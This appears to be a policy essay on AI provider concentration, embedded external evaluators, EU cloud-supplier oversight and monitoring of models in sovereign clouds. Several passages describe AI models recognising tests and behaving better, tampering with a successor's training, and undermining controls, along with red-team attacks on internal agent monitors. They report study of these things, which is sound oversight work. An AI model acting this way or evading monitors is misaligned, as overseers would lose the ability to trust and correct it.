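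The United States therefore weakened its power to cut off access by using it, because every government that responds by building or hosting a model at home puts one more system beyond the reach of the next American order, even if that order is wise. The next order may also be easier to give. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With those controls, Washington could cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, and would lose the strongest domestic reason to restore access quickly.

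### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Withdrawing a model is a blunt response, so it is better to find problems before release. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. A model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

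When there are only a few frontier developers, evaluators can examine most of the field at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part during the same month. METR also reuses what it learns. In March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and in October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises exposed new vulnerabilities. Repeating this work across the 63 national model projects in the CNAS index would take far more specialists than a few nonprofits employ.

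The companies used to keep tight control over what evaluators published. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could study the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual guardrails, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a six-person METR team. The company reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety but can let outsiders examine it and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can require the team to remove certain sensitive ones.

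OpenAI followed a month later with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for what each group may study, who it may talk to and when it may publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

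Some safety researchers thought this fell well short of the access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under, so readers can at least judge what its findings leave out.

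### What the evaluators concluded

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. It based this on the claims that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about was unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment it had failed to notice was very unlikely. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would weaken the evidence for all of these claims.

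In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively accepted that the risk was probably low, but found Anthropic's argument for this inadequate. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

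That verdict should worry anyone who relies on the present arrangement, because limited capability is the one protection that disappears as models improve. But the review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report, before METR's staff had their new access, so the uncertainty might be partly due to how little they could see.

METR's next review, of a different risk, suggests that access doesn't remove the uncertainty. In November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, this time with extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning, and METR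 couldn't settle whether they had, even with its access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read it.

The public saw little of that evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In October, Anthropic had redacted nothing, even though it then had the right to veto the whole review. With more access, METR saw more that it had to keep confidential, so readers have to take more of its judgement on trust. METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe what kind of evidence was missing.

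Concentration is also a problem among evaluators. METR now has staff or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reports two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that knows the secrets of several frontier developers is an attractive target. If its methods have a blind spot, it will also miss the same problems at every company it reviews.

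### How the EU supervises critical cloud suppliers

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under agreements they negotiated with the companies. Financial supervisors in the European Union have a legal right to examine technology suppliers, which they gained because banks had come to depend on so few of them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets supervisors deal directly with a cloud company instead of only through the banks that use it.

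Every bank, insurer and investment firm covered by the law keeps a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. The three European supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, combine the registers and look for suppliers whose failure would spread through the financial system. They consider how many important institutions use a supplier, whether those institutions need it for critical work, and how easily they could replace it. If the authorities propose to designate a supplier as critical, it has six weeks to respond. If the designation goes ahead, one of the authorities becomes its lead overseer.

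The lead overseer can demand documents, open investigations and inspect premises. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. The overseer can recommend that the supplier fix a weakness but can't order it to. The supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain its refusal, and the overseer can make a refusal public. As a last resort, national supervisors can tell banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

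In November 2025 the authorities published their first list of critical suppliers, with 19 names, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with SAP, Deutsche Telekom and Orange. The list gave Europe's supervisors an official record, based on actual contracts, of which companies the financial system depends on, though it doesn't make any bank safer by itself. No regulator has a comparable register of which hospitals, ministries or power companies depend on which AI models.

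The European procedure is slower than the American order of 12 June and gives the overseer less power over the company. But it has written criteria, a right of reply and a step between doing nothing and switching everything off. Its scope is narrower than AI safety, because the overseer examines whether a supplier manages its technology risks well enough to keep financial services secure and running. The overseer has no mandate to judge whether a model on the supplier's machines would help someone design a weapon.

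The law also depends on concentration because supervisors may not designate a supplier as critical if it works in only one member state, for financial firms that operate only there. If European banks moved from the hyperscalers to purely national clouds, each of those clouds might be too small or too local to be designated, and supervisors would again have to ask the banks about it.

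## Does spreading AI over many providers reduce the risks of concentration?

Close supervision of a few companies is worth little if they become strong enough to resist it. It is also worth little to people whose own government isn't the one supervising. These are the main reasons for wanting more providers, along with the fear of a failure that hits everybody at once. The argument usually goes like this:

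1. A few very large providers can shape the rules that should restrain them.
2. Governments depend on these providers so heavily that they dare not punish them.
3. The state with authority over the providers can use them against other states.
4. When one provider fails, a large share of the world's AI services fails with it.
5. If there were more providers, these things would happen less often or do less damage.

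There is decent evidence for all four dangers of concentration. It is less certain that more providers would reduce them, because a new provider may depend on the existing ones or be a monopoly in its own country.

### Who writes the rules

Regulatory capture happens when a dominant company shapes the rules to protect established firms rather than the public. This is roughly the definition in *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has faced the charge repeatedly this year.

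The latest round of the debate began on 30 November 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law for frontier AI that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside the laboratories, and limit how fast companies may use AI to build better AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that, under the plan, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training runs or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called this regulatory capture. He argued that a big laboratory can absorb the fixed costs, especially if it sells a single family of models, but that the rules can't work for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

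The point about fixed costs is sound. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), so it would spend about 0.015 percent of its revenue on compliance. India's sovereign AI firms have raised about $3 million each on average, so most of them would have to stop developing models under the same rule.

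Amodei answers that the rules wouldn't apply to smaller companies. Sacks had made the same charge in August, and Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors. His example was California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported and which he said exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He also argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect weak people better than mob justice does. In his view, AI concentrates power with or without regulation because the best models need so much computing. He has admitted some unease about this concentration. In February, Fortune (2026) reported his remark that there was "a certain randomness" in who ended up leading the industry.

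Whether the exemptions answer Sacks's objection depends on the cutoff for a frontier model. In October a draft bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. It treated a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. Sacks wrote at the time that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He criticized the same cutoff again on 30 November. It is about one-hundredth of the computation used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

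That is a good objection, and it matters especially for sovereign developers. Training South Korea's A.X K1 took about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, a rough guess, the total was about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A successor trained with three times as much computation would cross the cutoff and still be far behind the frontier. But Congress could raise the cutoff, so the disagreement between Sacks and Amodei is narrower than the word "capture" suggests.

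A higher cutoff would exempt more small models from the rules. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that users can download and strip of their guardrails. Generous exemptions therefore leave a growing number of sovereign providers unsupervised, although applying strict rules to everyone favours the largest providers.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, worries about a different kind of capture, in which the industry ends up regulating itself. Writing about Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, he noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. More providers wouldn't solve that problem, which requires a public regulator with its own staff and money.

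More providers could still help such a regulator, because they would compete to influence it and it could hear from experts outside three or four companies. State-backed providers may not help in this way, because a company that the ministry funds has little need to lobby it.

### Companies that nobody can afford to punish

A regulator's threats work only if it can bear the consequences of carrying them out. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes how American arms manufacturers make that difficult by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in politically important districts. Companies that build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) might try the same, and could answer any talk of a shutdown by pointing to competition from China. Bostrom doubts that this would protect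 them for long, because a company with enormous profits and few employees is a tempting target for politicians, particularly if voters blame it for lost jobs.

The US government's order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June supports that doubt, since the government acted even though investors had valued the company at $965 billion the month before.

Smaller governments have less power over AI suppliers. If all of a country's hospitals use one foreign model, banning it would immediately hurt the hospitals but barely affect the supplier. European financial supervisors have the same problem with their last resort, ordering banks to leave a cloud company, because the banks can leave only if another company can take them. A second supplier therefore strengthens the regulator, provided that customers can switch in practice.

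A single national champion doesn't have this effect, because its government would have to either tolerate the champion's faults or give up the country's independence in AI. South Korea has five teams, so it could drop one and still have four.

### One state's leverage over others

Since the June order, the British government has been studying how losing access to American models would harm the country. Kahn cites a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that officials fear lower productivity and greater exposure to AI-enabled cyberattacks. Britain's response includes a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million sovereign AI fund.

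Spending of this kind reduces foreign leverage only at the layer where it creates an alternative. Amodei makes the related point that open-weight models don't remove the concentration, because they shift power towards whoever has the most chips. He sells closed models and so has an interest in saying this, but the market for chips supports his claim.

Still, a national model slows the harm from being cut off. The damage from a halt in chip sales builds up over years, so the country has time to negotiate or find another supplier.

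Hosting a foreign AI company's data centres can give a state some leverage. Bostrom observes that the state could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises. The United Arab Emirates, which will host a large OpenAI cluster, could in principle do this, but it would then need Nvidia to keep supplying it.

### One AGI project or several

The most careful comparison of concentrated and dispersed AI development is about the frontier. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares merging Western countries' efforts to build AGI with keeping them separate, in terms of power, racing and security.

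Merging AI projects into one would concentrate power by removing rivals who have both the expertise to notice misconduct and a reason to expose it. It would also remove the commercial pressure to sell the best systems, so the rest of the world would have worse access to them. Because a government's attention is limited, a single project would also become more closely tied to the state than any one of several would. Hadshar and Davidson fear that this concentration would make a coup easier, because insiders could build a secret loyalty into the AI (a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group) and few outsiders would have the expertise to find it.

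Careful design could limit some of this. The project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could forbid it to fund political campaigns or buy media companies. Forethought considers these protections weaker than real competition because they are only policies. A monopoly that has promised to share can break that promise, whereas a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive. Most people also behave better when they need others' cooperation, and the people in charge would have fewer equals who could refuse it.

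The effect on racing is less clear. A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, but China might speed up in response, and competitors can also push each other to be safer. The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project has fewer systems to defend and probably gets better help from the government. But it also has more staff and buildings where something can go wrong, and as a bigger prize it would attract heavier and earlier attacks.

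Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. That guess depends on the government being able to regulate and secure several projects, and on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is lower than many people's estimates. A reader with a higher estimate would worry more about racing.

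The case for several frontier projects doesn't easily apply to fifty sovereign providers. Competitors restrain a frontier company when they can match its products and understand its methods. A national laboratory whose model is years behind can do neither, although it trains people who might later work for a regulator. Each new laboratory is also another site to secure.

Forethought suggests two other ways to keep a leading company from getting too far ahead. The law could require the company to offer cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Sovereign providers would then get much better models than most of them could train themselves.

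### Spreading ownership without adding developers

Bostrom's proposal leaves development with one or a few companies and spreads the ownership instead. In the most detailed version, "AGI Corp" is a publicly traded American company. People, pension funds and governments everywhere may buy its shares, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. Some classes of shares carry more votes, and the company could reserve those for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The American government regulates safety and promises not to nationalise the company. Some of the company's data centres are in other countries, which makes it harder for any one government to seize all of it.

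Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than a national project, even one in which every American had an equal stake. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone owns the same) to 1 (one person owns everything). Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population, so if they alone owned the project in equal shares, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which is only slightly more equal, and both figures are near the top of the scale. Spreading ownership also doesn't always spread influence, since three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies.

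The plan also offers little protection against export controls. If foreigners had owned half of Anthropic in June, the order would still have stopped them from using Fable 5. Bostrom accepts that a host government may restrict sales abroad, but argues that foreign shareholders would at least share in the profits and vote on what the company does. A small state that wants its services to continue during a dispute would benefit more from its own data centre than from shares.

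Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. With several, more of the profit goes to customers, but each company has less power to prevent harm, because if it refuses to build a dangerous product, another may build it.

### What a national champion changes

Suppose ten countries of equal size each close their market to foreign AI and give it to one national company. The effective number of suppliers across the ten markets is then ten, but each citizen has only one. For a ministry that used to buy half its AI from one American company, 30 percent from a second and 20 percent from a third, the effective number would fall from 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6, to one.

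A national champion mostly moves concentrated power to a smaller state, and whether that helps depends on the state. In a democracy with working courts, citizens gain a company they can sue and a minister they can vote out. Under an authoritarian government, they may lose the only supplier that could refuse the government's requests. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance and faced consequences for it, but a company owned by an interior ministry is unlikely to refuse the same request.

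Forethought's point about limited government attention applies even more strongly to small countries, where the same few officials may fund the national champion, buy from it and regulate it. A badly governed champion can do less harm abroad than a badly governed frontier company, but only while the champion's models remain less capable.

### When a large provider fails

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* raises resilience as one concern about concentration in the AI supply chain, and cloud outages illustrate it well. On 20 October 2025, two automated processes in Amazon Web Services' Northern Virginia region interfered with each other and, by Amazon's account, left the internet address of a widely used database service blank. Engineers restored the address in about three hours, but other services that relied on the database had trouble for most of the day. Ookla,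 whose Downdetector site collects outage complaints, counted more than 17 million reports from over 60 countries about more than 3,500 companies. Those affected in Britain included banks and the tax authority.

Complaints are a crude measure of harm, but the episode supports the case for more providers because Microsoft's and Google's clouds kept running. Few of Amazon's customers could move to them that morning, though, since a second provider helps only those who have already paid to set up their systems there.

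A sovereign provider can be just as fragile. On 26 September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon took 647 government systems offline and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup. The state owned the building, machines and data, but had kept too many systems and files at one site.

### Models that make the same mistakes

AI adds a kind of failure that backup servers can't fix, because every copy of a model gives the same wrong answers. Using different models may help less than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and in screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen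 at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models similar to itself. A regulator that uses one country's AI to check another's may therefore miss errors that both make.

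Some of the overlap probably comes from the tests, since a badly written question can lead different models to the same wrong answer. A shared mistake on a test also doesn't prove that two models' safeguards would fail together. But these results weaken the assumption that a country gets an independent system by training a model from scratch, since most developers train their models on much the same internet data.

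### Two ways to count the risk

Let each provider fail in a given year with probability p, and assume that the failures are independent. A user who can switch freely loses service only if all n providers fail together:

P(all fail) = pⁿ

With p = 0.02 and five providers, this is 0.02⁵, or 3.2 in a billion.

For other harms, one failure is enough. If a single careless release can cause a disaster, safety requires every provider to be careful, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The risk is what remains:

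P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Providers | All fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 1 in 2,500 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 1 in 125,000 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 3.2 in a billion | 9.6% |
| 50 | practically zero | 64% |

Having two or three providers gives nearly all the protection against outages that having many would, but the risk that one of them will release a model carelessly keeps growing as many more are added.

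A shared base model changes the figures in both columns. Suppose each of the five providers still has a 2 percent chance of failing, but half of that risk comes from a flaw in a base model they all use. The chance that all five fail together is then about 1 percent, roughly three million times the figure for independent providers. If the shared flaw accounts for only a twentieth of the risk, the chance is still about 0.1 percent. Most sovereign developers that adapt a foreign model choose from a few model families, so these higher figures are more realistic for them than the figure for independent providers.

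The effect is reversed for careless releases. If fifty providers could only fail together, the chance of at least one failure would stay at 2 percent. A common base with good safeguards can therefore reduce this risk while increasing the first kind, as long as nobody removes the safeguards.

A harmful release can happen even when everyone is careful, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their example, several scientists have accidentally created a dangerous virus, and each must decide whether publishing the work would do more good than harm. They all mean well, but their estimates contain errors. Any one of them can publish alone, so the most optimistic scientist in effect decides for everyone. If each would wrongly approve a harmful publication with probability p, the group's risk is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,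 and adding members raises it even if they are just as conscientious. The paper recommends that people in this position defer to the group, for example by taking a vote.

Voting can create a new risk, however. In *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) proposed governing AI through votes recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so that more people's moral views would count. They conceded that any member asked to vote on a dangerous discovery could leak it, and that an AI system running on a blockchain would be hard to shut down. These concessions are somewhat more credible because all three worked for Algovera, which promotes decentralised AI and paid for the research.

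The first formula fits outages, at least for users who have a working alternative. A court can switch to another provider for translation for a day, and a hospital can do the same for note-taking. The second formula fits harms that nobody can undo, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights or the public release of a model that helps people make biological weapons. But n should count only the providers whose models have dangerous capabilities that freely available models lack. Few sovereign providers meet that condition today, so the 64 percent figure would apply only in a future with fifty frontier-level developers.

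Many everyday harms fit neither formula. Suppose 100 million people take medical advice from AI, and each provider has a 2 percent chance of a serious flaw. On average, 2 million people are exposed, whether there is one provider or fifty of equal size. With one provider, either nobody is exposed or all 100 million are. With fifty independent providers, some people will probably be exposed, but almost never more than a small fraction. Regulators can cope with small failures more easily, and can compare providers to find the bad ones. This may be the best practical argument for having many providers, but it too fails if all fifty use the same base model.

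### How experts rate concentration and competition

The formulas don't measure how bad each danger is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about this in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks over the following five years on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic, for instance more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses).

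The experts rated power centralisation and competitive dynamics almost equally severe, with averages of 3.47 and 3.49, and both were among the five most severe risks. If governments and companies carried on as before, the experts gave power centralisation an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and competitive dynamics 16.6 percent, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the difference means little. When all the experts chose their three greatest worries, 23.5 percent included power centralisation, ranking it second, after weapons and cyberattacks.

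The experts' estimates of the two risks diverged when they assumed that governments and companies would take practical, affordable precautions. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to 7 percent, but the chance from power centralisation fell only to 11 percent. One expert explained that the companies building AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits, so their advantage reinforces itself. This fits Forethought's view that governments can restrain several competitors more easily than they can take power back from one.

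The numbers are expert opinions, and each expert may have imagined different "practical precautions" because Saeri and colleagues left the term vague. Their definition of power centralisation also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which could harm a country however many providers there are.

For most of the 24 risks, the experts held governments and the developers of general-purpose models mainly responsible. They assigned comparatively little responsibility to the companies that supply computing power, although most sovereign AI projects are adding providers of this kind.

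## Who can monitor a model that runs in a sovereign cloud?

Compute providers may matter more to safety than those experts' ratings suggest, because the company whose machines run a model is often the only one that can notice misuse. When a government moves a closed foreign model into a cloud under national control, the developer usually can no longer see how people use it. Whether anyone else monitors that use depends on the kind of cloud.

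Meinhardt and colleagues sort the sovereign clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google into three types. In the least strict, the company runs its own cloud and adds technical controls for the customer. In the second, a local partner runs a separate cloud with the company's technology. The strictest type is air-gapped, with no connection to the company's network or the internet.

### When the hyperscaler stays in charge

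Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own cloud and says in its data terms that OpenAI can't see customers' prompts or the answers they get. Microsoft does the monitoring instead. Filters check prompts and answers for harmful content as they pass through. Another system looks for signs of repeated abuse. If it finds any, Microsoft may have AI models and, where necessary, its own employees review a sample of the customer's prompts and answers. For deployments in the European Economic Area, those employees are based there.

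Microsoft lets some customers apply to turn off sample storage and human review. Automated review may continue, and Microsoft can restrict customers it finds responsible for severe or repeated abuse, or ask them to accept human review again. A ministry with confidential files has a strong reason to apply. If Microsoft approves, an investigator who arrives a month later will have to rely on the ministry's own records. Anthropic's 30-day retention of traffic from its most capable models is stricter, but Microsoft's terms are closer to what a sovereign customer wants.

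Customers also have to choose the right settings. Under a Global deployment, Microsoft stores data in the region the customer picked but may process prompts in any region where the model runs.

The hyperscaler and the developer can still change or withdraw the model for every customer, and their home government can order them to. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, and to compensate customers whose data they disclose in breach of EU data protection law. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the added controls don't remove the customer's exposure to the United States.

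### When a local partner runs the cloud

S3NS, the joint venture of Thales and Google, separates the two roles much further. Google supplies the technology, and S3NS's own staff run it on separate machines. *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026) reports that Google's employees have no access to the main S3NS cloud and that Google is thought to own about 20 percent of the company. According to Google Cloud's product page, the partner bills customers, and Google's console doesn't show how much they use.

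S3NS also decides which updates its customers get. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes the procedure. S3NS diverts each Google update into a quarantine environment that holds no customer data. Its staff use automated tools to take the code apart, check it against security criteria and compare its behaviour with the previous version. They decide whether to install the update only after these checks. About five million system components go through this process every year.

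This gives a French company a veto over American software, which is useful if an update is malicious or faulty but can also delay a good one. According to Patience, customers used to wait about six months for a new service after Google delivered it, and S3NS now expects to cut this to about a month. Those figures are for new services, and an urgent fix may well arrive faster.

In March 2026 S3NS didn't yet offer Gemini, Google's closed model. Customers could deploy models themselves, and the managed AI services planned for later in the year were to start with open models only. S3NS is therefore good evidence of how a partner handles ordinary cloud software, but so far it provides little evidence of how one would handle a closed frontier model.

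### When nothing connects to the outside

Google has offered Gemini for customers' own data centres since August 2025, in both connected and air-gapped versions. SC Media lists three Singaporean government agencies among the early adopters. Microsoft (2026) announced in February that customers could run large AI models on their own hardware in fully disconnected environments.

Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how staff bring software into an isolated system. They download it on a computer with internet access, copy it to a portable drive and carry the drive into the site. There they use a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, to confirm that the file hasn't been altered. The developer can't remotely update or recall a model on such a system, so a ministry can keep using a version that the developer has replaced everywhere else.

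Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts that some air-gapped systems are as isolated as the name suggests. They also note that many European defence agencies may still be exposed to an American "kill switch" because they depend so heavily on American cloud companies.

### Keys and confidential computing

When customers keep their own encryption keys, the cloud provider has to get the key from the customer's equipment before it can decrypt any stored data. Once the customer revokes the key, the stored files would be unreadable to a thief, an employee of the provider or a foreign court.

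A prompt has to be readable while the model works on it, so the host could in principle read it then too. Confidential computing prevents this. The chip sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the host's administrators can't inspect. Before sending anything, the customer's program requests proof of which software is running there, a check known as remote attestation. According to Google Cloud, the prompt then stays encrypted from the customer's device until it is inside the protected area, and the answer is encrypted on the way back. Nvidia advertises the same protection for prompts and models on its newer chips, even against the people who operate the infrastructure. This also suits developers of closed models, who would otherwise be handing their weights to someone else's data centre.

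Encryption prevents everyone who lacks the key from reading a ministry's prompts, whatever their reason for looking. It stops a foreign intelligence service, but it also stops the developer from noticing that a hacker with a stolen password is using the ministry's account to write malware, or that the ministry is using the model to draw up lists of its critics.

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI consider how cloud companies might watch for misuse without reading everything. An automated system could keep and inspect logs only when a very precise filter flags something like work on a pathogen. The company could also look for unusual bursts of computing, which might reveal a large search for software vulnerabilities. They think these methods would work best together, but warn that monitoring the content of highly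 confidential work may need better confidential computing than exists today. They also doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

In principle, a developer could put its misuse filter inside the protected area and use attestation to check that nobody had removed it. The filter could block a known kind of attack without showing anyone the prompts. But it couldn't replace stored records, because investigators often don't know what to look for until afterwards. Anthropic, for example, found its models' break-ins by searching old transcripts.

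Google already uses attestation to control whether a model can keep running. In the connected version of Gemini for customers' own buildings, the model runs in protected virtual machines that need a constant internet link to Google. If the link fails for more than 30 minutes, the machines shut down until it returns, according to Google Cloud's documentation. A developer could use such a link to withdraw a dangerous model without reading any prompts. But this arrangement would give a government little protection from an order like the one against Fable 5, and a damaged cable could have the same effect as the order.

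### Whose courts can demand the logs

The CLOUD Act covers data in an American company's "possession, custody, or control", so moving data to Frankfurt doesn't put it beyond the Act's reach if such a company runs the data centre. Customer-held encryption keys limit what the company can hand over in readable form, but it would still have information such as account details and billing records.

A partner cloud tries to remove the American company's control over the data. S3NS's managers told Patience that they would reject an American demand for data and that Google has no technical means of taking the data on its own. Their argument is plausible, since S3NS is subject to French law and Thales owns a majority of it. But they sell the protection they are describing, and an American court might disagree about how much control Google has. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud offers weaker protection.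 Its staff live in the EU and its machines are separate from Amazon's other clouds, but Amazon owns all of it through German subsidiaries.

A sovereign cloud that protects a ministry from foreign surveillance can also slow down a criminal investigation. If someone used a model in Microsoft's cloud to attack an American hospital, American police could request the records from Microsoft. If the model ran at S3NS, they would have to ask the French authorities for help. If it ran in an air-gapped system, they would depend on the agency that might be at fault.

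The table assumes a closed American model that a government uses in its own country.

| Oversight task | Hyperscaler cloud with added controls | Partner-operated cloud | Air-gapped system |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | Hyperscaler, less if the customer opts out of human review; developer only if its terms require it | Partner | Customer or its contractor |
| Hold the encryption keys | Hyperscaler or customer | Partner or customer | Customer or its contractor |
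| Test a new version before use | Developer and hyperscaler | Also the partner, in quarantine | Also the customer and its contractors |
| Enforce the terms of use | Hyperscaler, by restricting the account | Partner | Customer, on itself |
| Update the model | Developer and hyperscaler, for everyone at once | Partner, once the developer supplies a new version | Customer's staff, who carry it in |
| Withdraw the model | Developer, hyperscaler or customer | Partner or customer | Customer |
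| Demand the records | American and national courts | National courts; American reach disputed | National courts, within secrecy rules |

### Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems

The fullest public account of a closed model inside isolated government systems comes from a lawsuit. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it argued, among other things, that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no way to do this. Once the company hands the model over to the department or a contractor, it can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down.

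Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. But Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. The company also can't patch a deployed model the way it could patch ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the cloud companies and the department then test before anyone may use it.

These facts come from Anthropic, which was trying to prove how little control it had. It had told an appeals court the same thing in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). But the government offered no evidence against these facts, and by August it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

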